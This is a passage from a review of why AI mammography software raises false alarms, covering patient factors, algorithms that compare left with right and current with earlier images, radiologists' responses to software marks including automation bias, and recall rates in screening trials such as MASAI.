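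A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the software scores a screen-detected cancer above a healthy examination 97% of the time, and an interval cancer 70% of the time, regardless of breast density. With the same scores for healthy women, the area under the curve is 0.94 if interval cancers make up 10% of all cancers, and 0.86 if they make up 40%.

The test is indirect because it doesn't give the false-positive rate in each density group. According to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026), a very high share of the screen-detected cancers received the top score of 10. Healthy women's scores could therefore rise from, say, 3 to 6 without much effect on the area under the curve, and a clinic with a low threshold would still see more false alarms. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* found no change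 in the area under the curve with density, but it notes that an earlier study by Dustler and colleagues found that Transpara gave systematically higher scores to normal examinations in some density categories. Density probably adds to AI systems' false alarms, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

### Age, race and breast size

The Duke study found clearer differences by age. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, those aged 71 to 80 had 1.9 times the odds of a false-positive case score, and those aged 41 to 50 had 0.6 times the odds. If 10% of the middle group received a false alarm, about 17% of the oldest group and 6% of the youngest would too. The oldest group also had 7.9 times the middle group's odds of a false-positive risk score, but here too a higher score is partly justified, because cancer becomes more common with age.

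Calcified arteries and old scars could explain much of the age effect on the case score, although the Duke team did not test this. The age effect matters when a clinic sets its threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to a population with the normal mix of ages. The false-positive rates were 130% to 232% higher than with thresholds set on a representative sample. Thresholds set on women aged 70 to 74 lowered the rates by 11% to 23%.

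Black women at Duke had 1.5 times the odds of a false-positive case score compared with white women (confidence interval 1.2 to 1.8), and Asian women had 0.7 times the odds (0.5 to 0.9). Hispanic women did not differ significantly from white women. These figures are adjusted for age and breast density. In RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms*, Nguyen suspects the training data is the cause, saying that few diverse image collections exist and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. That may be right, but the study had no information on which women's images the manufacturer had used, so it could not test this explanation.

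Breast size may also matter. Barre and colleagues found that larger breasts received higher case scores, perhaps because a larger image has more places where something can look suspicious. Differences by race remained in an analysis that included breast area, so size doesn't fully explain them. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference in specificity by age, race or density, but it covered only 202 women, all of whom had gone on to biopsy. A sample that small could easily miss differences as large as those seen at Duke, and including only women who had biopsies leaves out the many healthy women whose false alarms a radiologist would have dismissed at once.

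## Comparing left with right and present with past: algorithm experiments

Many of the false alarms in these reviews came from overlapping tissue, harmless calcifications and old scars. A radiologist can often dismiss such a finding as harmless if it shows in only one view, has a match in the opposite breast or has not changed for years on earlier mammograms. Kooi and Karssemeijer (2017) explain in *Classifying Symmetrical Differences and Temporal Change for the Detection of Malignant Masses* that a new patch is more suspicious because glandular tissue normally shrinks with age.

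Software that scans each image separately can't compare a patch with earlier mammograms or the opposite breast. To catch a new patch, it also has to flag identical-looking patches that are old or have a match in the opposite breast. Most early software worked this way, according to *Digital Mammography* (Chan, 2006), the final report of a University of Michigan project for the US Army.

These cues have exceptions. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, studies have found that 9% to 38% of breast cancers show in only one view. A program that deleted every mark without a match in the other view would miss those cancers, so lowering the score of such a mark is safer than removing it.

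### How software compares two breasts

One approach is to subtract one breast from the other. Celaya-Padilla, Martinez-Torteya and colleagues (2015), in *Bilateral Image Subtraction and Multivariate Models*, applied it to scanned films from 449 women. Their program works in five steps:

1. It separates the breast from the dark background.
2. It flips the image of the left breast so that it faces the same way as the right.
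3. It stretches the flipped image, using a grid of movable control points, until the two breasts match as closely as possible.
4. It subtracts one image from the other at every point and ignores the sign. Tissue that is equally bright in both breasts nearly vanishes, while unmatched tissue stays bright.
5. It takes 43 measurements from each original, subtracted and filtered image, and a statistical model combines the most useful ones into a verdict.

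The area under the ROC curve was 0.88 for telling women with malignant calcifications from healthy women, and 0.84 for women with malignant masses. But only 45 of the women were healthy, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate for screening.

Other programs first look for suspicious spots in each image and then compare only those spots with the opposite breast. Kooi and Karssemeijer's program finds the matching place from two landmarks, the nipple and the chest wall:

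q′ = q − p + p′

Here q is the position of the spot, p is the reference point derived from the landmarks in the same image, and p′ is the reference point in the opposite breast. If a spot is 40 millimetres from the chest wall and 20 millimetres above the nipple, the program finds the position at the same distances in the other breast. It cuts out a five-centimetre square around each position, and a network trained on many such pairs scores the spot, which should get a lower score if the two squares look alike.

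Matching a location in one mammogram to the same location in another is difficult. The nipple and chest wall are the only clear landmarks, and sometimes one of them is not visible. The technologist compresses each breast separately, which stretches the tissue unevenly and can shift it. Normal breasts aren't exact mirror images either, so even perfect alignment would leave harmless differences. Celaya-Padilla and colleagues had to drop nine women because the alignment failed.

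More flexible alignment is not necessarily better. Celaya-Padilla and colleagues regard stretching as an improvement on rigid alignment, but Kooi and Karssemeijer cite a comparison in which a simple shift worked better than warping. A program that can stretch an image freely may make normal tissue in one image match a tumour in the other, hiding the difference it is meant to detect.

Even a perfect comparison of left with right would not help with harmless findings that occur in only one breast. A surgical scar has no counterpart in the opposite breast, so the comparison should make it look more suspicious. An earlier mammogram would show that the scar was old.

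### False marks at the same sensitivity

Researchers can measure what a cue contributes by running a program with and without it and counting false marks at the same sensitivity. Chan's group did this for masses, with two kinds of comparison.

In the bilateral version, which Wu and colleagues from the group presented at a conference in 2006, the program measured texture and shape at each suspicious spot and at its counterpart in the opposite breast. It turned the differences into a symmetry score and combined this with the measurements from the single image. The two-view version relied on a lump lying roughly the same distance from the nipple in both views. The program drew a ring at that distance in the second view, searched it for similar spots, and raised or lowered the score according to how well they matched.

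In *Potential improvement of computerized mass detection on mammograms*, Paquerault, Petrick and colleagues (2006) tested another bilateral program on 172 pairs of breast images. They also tested a version in which people, rather than the program, paired the structures in the two breasts.

| Cue added | Source | Sensitivity | False marks per image without cue | False marks per image with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
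| Opposite breast | Chan | 70% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Opposite breast | Chan | 80% | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Opposite breast | Chan | 85% | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| Opposite breast, automatic pairing | Paquerault and colleagues | 70% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Opposite breast, manual pairing | Paquerault and colleagues | 70% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Second view | Chan | 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second view | Chan | 85% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Second view | Chan | 90% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

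In Chan's bilateral test at 80% sensitivity, comparison with the opposite breast removed a quarter of the false marks. This eliminated about one false mark per four-image examination and left more than three. Using the second view removed roughly 15%. Chan describes the bilateral results as preliminary.

The results of Paquerault and colleagues suggest that pairing is the weak step. Automatic pairing did not significantly reduce false marks, while manual pairing removed 42% of them. The manual result may overstate what better alignment could achieve, because a person matching two structures also uses some judgement about what normal tissue looks like.

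The second view may also help less than the count of marks suggests. *Combining two mammographic projections in a computer aided mass detection method* tested two-view matching on 948 examinations, 412 of them with cancer. At 0.1 false marks per image, matching raised the share of lesions detected from 56% to 61%, but it did not raise the share of women with cancer in whom the program detected it. Presumably the second view mostly helped the program mark a cancer in both images when it had already marked it in one.

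In 2008 the Michigan group combined the two kinds of comparison in a program that used all four images. AuntMinnie's *New mammo CAD approach lowers false positives* reports that the combination significantly improved the program's accuracy for masses.

### Neural networks with a second image

A neural network can learn from examples which differences matter, so its designers don't have to define symmetry. Kooi and Karssemeijer trained one on Dutch screening mammograms to tell malignant masses from harmless spots. They then gave it a second image patch, either from the opposite breast or from an earlier screening round, usually two years before.

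With a single patch, the area under the ROC curve was 0.870. It rose to 0.895 with the opposite breast and to 0.884 with the earlier mammogram. Neither gain was significant over the whole curve, but the gain from the opposite breast was significant where the false-positive rate was below 20%. This rate refers to candidate spots, and each woman had dozens of them, so a rate of 20% would still leave about ten false marks per woman.

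Part of the gain from earlier mammograms may not have come from comparison. Many of the women had no earlier mammogram, so Kooi and Karssemeijer tried two substitutes for the missing image. The area under the ROC curve was 0.884 with a black image but only 0.873 with a copy of the current image, barely better than with a single patch. A black image is a clue that the woman is at her first screen, when cancers are more common, so the network could have benefited from it without comparing anything. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance. Kooi and Karssemeijer expected larger gains once more earlier mammograms became available.

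Hagos, Gubern Mérida and Teuwen (2018), in *Improving Breast Cancer Detection using Symmetry Information with Deep Learning*, tested whether giving a network the opposite breast for comparison improved detection, using 7,196 examinations from several Dutch sites. For individual spots, the area under the curve rose only from 0.929 to 0.933, which could be due to chance. For whole examinations, the average sensitivity over a range of false-positive rates rose significantly, from 70.2% to 73.3%. In some published examples, the network gave a harmless patch a cancer probability above 0.9 from that patch alone, but below 0.1 when it also had the opposite breast. The comparison can therefore work as intended, though these examples don't establish how often it does.

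Relying on the opposite breast could be a disadvantage when there is no image of it, for instance after a mastectomy. For spots without a matching image, the area under the curve was 0.866 (confidence interval 0.788 to 0.930), although there were few such cancers.

Another study by Kooi's group used about 45,000 images. It found that lesion location, symmetry and patient data improved specificity, according to Fanning and Aktas (2025) in *Topological Conditioning for Mammography Models via a Stable Wavelet-Persistence Vectorization*.

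The experiments by Chan, Paquerault, Kooi and Hagos on paired images all concerned masses or other soft-tissue lesions, so they can't show whether comparing images would remove false alarms caused by calcifications, the largest group of false alarms from AI systems.

### Networks from 2025 and 2026

Newer research networks often analyze the whole examination at once. *A Hybrid CNN-VSSM model for Multi-View, Multi-Task Mammography Analysis* (2025) describes one that processes all four images, learns how much weight to give each, and produces a separate result for each breast. *Token-Based Dual-view Fusion and Adaptation of Large Vision Models* (2026) lists several that use cross-attention, in which the network learns which regions of one image are relevant to a region of another. Cross-attention could ease the alignment problem because the network does not rely on a fixed rule to find matching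 places.

One of the risk models in *Mammo-FM* (2025) uses the differences between a woman's left and right breasts to score her risk of cancer over the next five years. For each of two views, it maps how much the breasts differ at each location and takes the largest value. The score is the average of the two values. A single very asymmetrical spot can therefore determine the value for a view, so a scar or a misalignment might raise it as easily as a tumour.

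*The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) describes a network that uses the current mammogram and up to four earlier ones. Adding earlier mammograms consistently improved its predictions, but using them without the current one gave poorer results. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) describes a network that also uses earlier examinations and combines them with multiple views. Its attention was 8 to 12 times as dense inside tumours as in the surrounding breast.

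These results provide little evidence about false alarms. LongiMam predicts risk, and earlier mammograms could improve a risk score without helping software dismiss a harmless lump. Attention maps show which parts of an image influence a network, but they don't measure how many healthy women it would flag. The Michigan experiments are cruder and 20 years old, but they are more relevant here because they measured false marks at a fixed sensitivity.

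### Radiologists with and without earlier mammograms

There is much more evidence on how earlier mammograms affect human readers' performance. *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* (Akwo, Trieu and Lewis, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. Six of them, led by Thurfjell, Sumkin, Yankaskas, Soh, Kim and Trieu, reported both sensitivity and specificity.

The table converts these to false-positive rates and adds a rough calculation of d′ (d-prime), which measures how well readers distinguish women with cancer from women without it. It is the difference between the average suspicion readers feel about the two groups, in standard deviations, so guessing gives a d′ of 0. In the standard model, d′ stays the same if readers merely become more cautious about recalling women, so it helps separate better judgement from a higher threshold for recall.

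| Study | Examinations | False-positive rate, without → with priors | Sensitivity, without → with priors | d′, without → with priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurfjell, 2000 | 150 | 13.3% → 3.7% | 69% → 62% | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| Sumkin, 2003 | 128 | 37% → 28% | 73% → 71% | 0.9 → 1.1 |
| Yankaskas, 2011 | 1,157,980 | 14.3% → 6.5% | 87.4% → 78.9% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Soh, 2014 | 200 | 13% → 9% | 76% → 80% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
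| Kim, 2017 | 116 | 14.1% → 6.2% | 69.4% → 69.4% | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| Trieu, 2023 | 540 | 25.1% → 21.3–22.9% | 80.3% → 71.2–78.5% | 1.5 → 1.3–1.6 |

The false-positive rate was lower with earlier mammograms in all six studies, although Soh's team found no significant effect. Kim's result is the easiest to interpret, because sensitivity stayed the same while the false-positive rate fell by more than half. But that experiment included only 24 cancers and three radiologists, who read tomosynthesis together with ordinary mammograms.

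In the largest study, by Yankaskas, much of the difference may come from differences in the radiologists' threshold for recall. Radiologists with earlier mammograms raised fewer than half as many false alarms but also missed more cancers, and d′ hardly changed. The study compared different women in routine practice, and many of those without earlier mammograms were presumably at their first screen, where radiologists may be more willing to recall.

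Trieu's study, *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, is the main counter-evidence. It reports that readers found more of the cancers and had a higher area under the ROC curve without earlier mammograms than with earlier mammograms from the same manufacturer's equipment. But it compared different groups of cases, so the cases with earlier mammograms may have been harder.

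Four of the five studies in the review that measured the area under the ROC curve found no improvement from earlier mammograms. This is compatible with the lower false-positive rates, because the area averages over every possible threshold, including many that no screening programme would use. In an experiment by Varela that Kooi and Karssemeijer cite, removing the earlier mammograms worsened readers' performance most at high specificity, where screening operates. In another they cite, by Roelofs, readers judged lesions better with earlier mammograms but found no more of them. Earlier mammograms therefore seem to help readers mainly to interpret what they find.

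Screening statistics show the same pattern. In Australia, *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports 120 false positives per 1,000 first digital screens and 41.8 per 1,000 later ones. *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening* reports that radiologists in Taiwan recalled 9.7% of women at first visits and 4.2% at follow-up visits. Women at first screens differ in other ways too, so these figures, like the contrast between first and later screens in the study by Kelly and colleagues, are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

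### What radiologists can tell from the opposite breast

Left-right symmetry has been studied much less. Radiologists often call it an important clue, but in 2017 Kooi and Karssemeijer knew of no study that had compared readers' performance with and without the mammogram of the opposite breast.

In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second and asked how abnormal each looked. The radiologists' d′ was 1.14 when they saw both of a woman's breasts and 1.16 when they saw only one, so seeing the pair gave no advantage in so brief a view.

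When the researchers paired breasts from two different women, d′ fell to 0.66. The mismatch evidently made readers less accurate, but they could still tell normal from abnormal better than chance. Evans and colleagues conclude that symmetry may contribute to this first impression but isn't necessary for it.

In one test, radiologists saw a single breast, either from a healthy woman or the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They still told the two apart better than chance, with a d′ of 0.59. At that level, a reader would rate the breast from the woman with cancer as more suspicious about two times in three. The image showed no visible tumour and no second breast for comparison, so the clue must have been in the tissue itself.

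Further tests narrowed down what the clue might be. Radiologists did almost as well when the images kept only fine detail (d′ of 0.97, against 1.06 for the full images) but poorly when they kept only coarse shapes (0.26). They picked up a weak signal from small patches of tissue away from the tumour (0.33 to 0.40), but they could not say where the tumour was. Their ratings did not follow breast density, although the researchers could not entirely rule out density as the clue.

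The effect is real but unreliable. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with images that included the opposite breast, and radiologists again beat chance by a small margin. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists agreed poorly with one another and often agreed poorly with their own earlier ratings of the same images.

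These experiments weaken the idea that human readers outperform software chiefly because they compare left with right, but they don't show that the comparison is useless. They tested whether readers could sense something wrong in a half-second glimpse, whereas a radiologist in a clinic has time to find a particular patch, check the other breast and decide that the patch is harmless.

### Which missing cue matters most

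Of the missing cues that could explain why AI systems raise more false alarms than radiologists, earlier mammograms have the strongest evidence. In all six studies in the table, readers had higher false-positive rates without earlier mammograms. In the Norwegian review of AI false alarms involving calcifications, radiologists judged far more of the examinations normal when they had earlier mammograms.

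Nearly all of this evidence comes from human readers, which is its weakness. A direct test would add earlier mammograms to a current AI system and count false positives among screened women at the same sensitivity. Kooi and Karssemeijer's experiment was a small step toward such a test, and its gain was not significant.

Giving software the image of the opposite breast reduced false marks in Chan's experiment, but no comparable experiment shows that radiologists raise more false alarms without that image. Its absence can't explain most of the false marks that classic CAD placed, since about three quarters of the false marks remained at 80% sensitivity after Chan's group added it. Adding the second view made even less difference.

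Neither Transpara 1.7.1 nor version 1.2 of Google's system could use earlier mammograms. Later versions may differ, so a clinic needs to check the one it plans to buy. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, knew of the idea, since its co-founder Karssemeijer was already experimenting with earlier mammograms in 2017.

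## How readers respond to false marks: reader experiments

A false mark leads to a false recall only if a reader accepts it. Marks may also make unmarked areas seem safer than they are, and a long run of false marks may lead readers to stop taking marks seriously.

### The usual experiment

Researchers usually study these effects with stored mammograms whose outcomes they know. The proportion of cancers in the set is much higher than in a screening clinic, because otherwise each reader would have to read thousands of examinations to see a few dozen cancers. The same readers judge the set with and without the software, either by judging each examination before and after seeing its marks or by reading the whole set twice, some weeks apart.

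Error rates from laboratory reading tests don't carry over to screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up only about 1% of the cases read, and the radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. The false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that no patient's care depended on their readings, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

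Readers also have more reason to accept a mark in an experiment than at work, because a mark is far more likely to be right when half the cases are cancers.

### Classic CAD and the marks that readers dismissed

*Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of two classic CAD products on images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST). Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with iCAD's SecondLook, and 15 others read a different 300 with ImageChecker Cenova. Half the cases in each set were cancers. The radiologists judged each case first without the marks and then with them.

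Radiologists kept the same cancer rating with CAD in about 98% of cases (Yee, 2014, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*). The small changes in sensitivity and specificity could all be due to chance.

The marks could have helped much more than they did. SecondLook marked 75% of the 150 cancers, while the radiologists found 49% on their own. So the software must have marked at least 39 cancers that a typical radiologist missed, yet that radiologist found only about three more after seeing the marks.

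Two earlier experiments found larger effects. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, by Ciatto and colleagues, describes a test in Florence in which all 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used the software. *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports that Robert Nishikawa's group in Chicago asked eight radiologists to read 300 cases, 66 of them with cancer. The table includes a rough calculation of d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier.

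| Test | Readers | Sensitivity, without → with CAD | False-positive rate, without → with CAD | d′, without → with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, 2003 | 19 | 32% → 42% | 17% → 24% | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Chicago, 2006 | 8 | 58% → 64% | 32% → 36% | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| DMIST, SecondLook | 14 | 49% → 51% | 11% → 13% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| DMIST, ImageChecker | 15 | 51% → 53% | 13% → 14% | 1.2 → 1.2 |

d′ hardly changed in any of the four tests. The marks seem mainly to have made radiologists more willing to recall patients. But averages over many readers can hide a small improvement, and four radiologists in each DMIST group did become significantly more accurate, though they were not the less experienced ones.

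The Chicago radiologists ignored about 70% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed at first. Accepting the other 30% raised their sensitivity by six points, so accepting all the correct marks would have raised it by about 20 points, to 78%.

The radiologists were still much more likely to accept a correct mark than a false one. The software made about two false marks per case, but they recalled only 9 more of the 234 women without cancer, or one extra recall for roughly every 50 false marks. They rejected correct marks twice as often when the software had marked a cancer in only one of the two views that showed it. Such cancers are often very subtle, according to Nishikawa.

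In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a British experiment, readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer the software had marked correctly. That figure includes cancers the readers had noticed for themselves, whereas Nishikawa's Chicago figure covers only cancers that readers had missed, so the two results may not conflict. The British readers had also trained for two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing false marks.

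Those readers recalled 7% of the healthy women who had at least one mark and 2% of those who had none. The marks may have caused some of the difference, but tissue that looks enough like cancer for the software to mark it will often worry a reader even without the mark.

### Do false marks teach readers to ignore true ones?

A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks for every correct one has good reason to expect the next mark to be false, and may only glance at it. This would explain why readers ignore so many correct marks. None of these experiments tested that explanation, which would require giving similar readers the same correct marks mixed with different numbers of false ones, for long enough that the readers learned what to expect.

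Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) provide some indirect evidence in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* They asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance of cancer from its prevalence, a CAD system's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the system's verdict, without a mammogram. When the verdict was positive, the radiologists gave lower estimates for systems with higher false-positive rates. But across all the questions, their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. The task was also very different from dismissing false marks every day for years.

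In the CADET II trial, readers ignored correct CAD marks in 16 of 201 cancers. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that Fiona Gilbert's team compared the readers' decisions with the size and number of the marks, among other things, and found no obvious pattern. There could still be one, because 16 cases are too few to rule it out.

A simpler explanation is that readers look at the marked spot but misjudge it. The cancers they miss at first tend to look the most like normal tissue, and a mark doesn't change their appearance. Software with fewer false marks should help if the problem is distrust, but readers who misjudge the spot need more information about it, such as how likely it is to be cancer.

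### When readers follow wrong suggestions

AI systems raise the opposite worry, that readers will trust them too much. The tendency to follow a computer's suggestion against one's own judgement is called automation bias.

Wrong suggestions can strongly influence radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion but only 46% of those with a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A wrong category doesn't always mean a wrong recall decision, so these figures can't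 be converted into false recalls.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the software's false alarms separately from the cancers it missed. Their full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100. The software had missed cancers in 14 of the cases, falsely marked 14 healthy women, and was right in the other 32.

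The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software had missed fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

On the 14 healthy women with false prompts, the readers' median false-positive rate fell from 79% without the software to 61% with it, although critics of CAD might expect false prompts to raise it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall without the software, but only two did with it, even though it displayed three false prompts.

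The prompts' scores may explain part of this. They were 35, 35 and 10 in that case, which could persuade a worried reader that a patch was probably harmless. Readers may also have stopped worrying about areas that had no prompt. Their fixations on the falsely prompted cases shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which the researchers take to indicate "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false prompts (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

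But the prompts may not be responsible. Readers may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, which was always the one with software. That would explain why they flagged fewer women both among those whose cancers the software missed and among healthy women with false prompts. The set included only six healthy women without prompts, too few to test this explanation.

The mammograms were also unusual in that a typical reader without software would have recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, which left plenty of room to reduce false alarms. In screening, most false marks appear on examinations that a reader would have passed as normal, where a mark can cause a false alarm but can hardly prevent one.

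A study of brain scans suggests that false marks may influence less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when they read without the software, but only 23% when they saw the finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

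Readers can spend time even on prompts they dismiss. In the *Radiology* study, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no visible prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though cases with many prompts may also have been harder to read.

### What human filtering removes, and what it costs

Readers seem to check a computer's reading more critically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists made the final decision after seeing what a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist, had marked. When the first reading was wrong, the radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn it if it came from the AI system.

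This scrutiny removed only some of the software's excess false alarms. The system's specificity was 71.5% on its own. Final specificity was 79.5% when the system read first and 83.6% when a radiologist read first. The radiologists corrected 63% of the false marks on large benign calcifications and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. They also dismissed 13 correct marks.

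The NHS arbitration study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the same trade-off on a much larger scale. It used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the original second reader with version 1.2 of Google's system. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs as arbitration panels, then decided 8,732 cases, some from the original pairs of human readers and the rest from the new pairs of one human and the AI system. Under one centre's rules, only disagreements went to arbitration, while under the other's, every recall did. The panels could see which opinion was the AI system's and which areas it had marked.

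| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women without cancer** | | |
| Flagged by either reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| **Cancers found at that screening** | | |
| Flagged by either reader | 100% | 99.1% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| **Interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening** | | |
| Flagged by either reader | 14% | 33% |
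| Recalled after arbitration | 6% | 8% |

Pairs that included the AI system had more false recalls than the other pairs before panels reviewed the cases, but slightly fewer afterwards. The panels overruled 2,307 of the system's 3,124 false recalls (74%), but also 93 of its correct ones. Of those 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening.

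The panels therefore removed about 25 false alarms for each correct recall they overruled. That exchange is worthwhile if up to 20 false alarms are acceptable per additional cancer found, as in the earlier example. The harm was probably smaller than this ratio implies, because a recall would not have helped all 93 women. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the software had marked the wrong place. If we count only the other 48, the panels removed nearly 50 false alarms for each cancer they might have caught.

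The loss was mostly in early detection, the AI system's main advantage. Before arbitration, the pairs with AI had flagged 73 more interval and next-round cancers than the human pairs, but afterward they were ahead by only ten.

The panels dropped 75% of the interval and next-round cancers flagged by pairs with AI, but they also dropped about 60% of those flagged by human pairs, so distrust of the software can't be the whole reason. Many of these cancers must have been hard to recognise.

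Earlier mammograms probably contributed to the panel's decisions to dismiss alarms for 93 cancers. They were available for 75% of those cancers but only 51% of all the cases that reached arbitration in the AI group. A panel that saw no change since the last screening would have had a reason to dismiss the alarm. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI system unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications. Both complaints match weaknesses that other studies have found in AI systems.

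False marks may also have made readers distrust the correct ones. The 93 overruled examinations averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But the cancers in those 93 examinations were also fainter than most, so the comparison doesn't establish that false marks were the cause.

### Remedies tested on readers

One proposed remedy is to show marks only on request. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with untrained volunteers, who searched mammograms for cancers that she had inserted into 10% of the images. When marks appeared automatically, the volunteers raised false alarms on 30% of images and missed 26% of the cancers. When they had to ask for the marks, which they did in only 34% of cases, false alarms fell to 17% but misses rose to 32%. Their overall ability to tell cancer from normal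 tissue was no better than with automatic marks.

In a second experiment, Kunar always showed the marks, but only after the volunteers had given a first answer. The volunteers missed fewer cancers than with automatic marks and raised no more false alarms. However, they also looked at every image twice, which alone might explain the improvement. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, which found that people who knew marks would follow searched less of the image beforehand.

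Results from radiologists give less support for reading the images before seeing the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own judgement. When they saw it afterwards, they still changed a correct answer to match it in 34%.

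Adding heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the software, reduced both figures to about 17%. The heatmap session came last, so practice may also have helped.

Strong warnings about the software's errors may also make people less dependent on its marks. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a strong warning had this effect but a mild one made no difference.

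Another approach is to show readers the software's confidence in each mark. Classic CAD could already do this by varying the size of its marks, and in Gilbert's experiment readers recalled healthy women more often when the marks were larger. Among healthy women with marks only for calcifications, readers recalled 5 of the 11 with a large mark and 2 of the 72 with only small ones. The large marks may have been on more suspicious tissue, but displaying confidence could also make a false mark more persuasive.

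A newer design sorts the software's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group that radiologists should judge without relying on the software. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports a sensitivity of 95% with this guidance, 73% with standard AI and 62% without AI. Radiologists therefore found more cancers with the guidance, but specificity did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that it reduced their false alarms.

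## Recall rates when AI and radiologists work together: trials and clinics

Since 2021, radiologists in several countries have used AI in working screening programmes when deciding which women to recall for tests. The recall rate hardly changed in Sweden, in Germany or at an American hospital, but it rose by about 15% in Córdoba, Spain. Several of these programmes used the same software, and they differed more in how many people read each examination and whether anyone could overrule an alarm.

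### MASAI: a randomized trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides the strongest evidence because women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms analyzed with or without the software. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, it was the first randomized trial of AI-supported screening to report results.

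A trial at four sites in south-west Sweden randomized 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the workflow in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Transpara 1.7.0 scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to finish reading before they displayed the marks. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

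| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False-positive recalls | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

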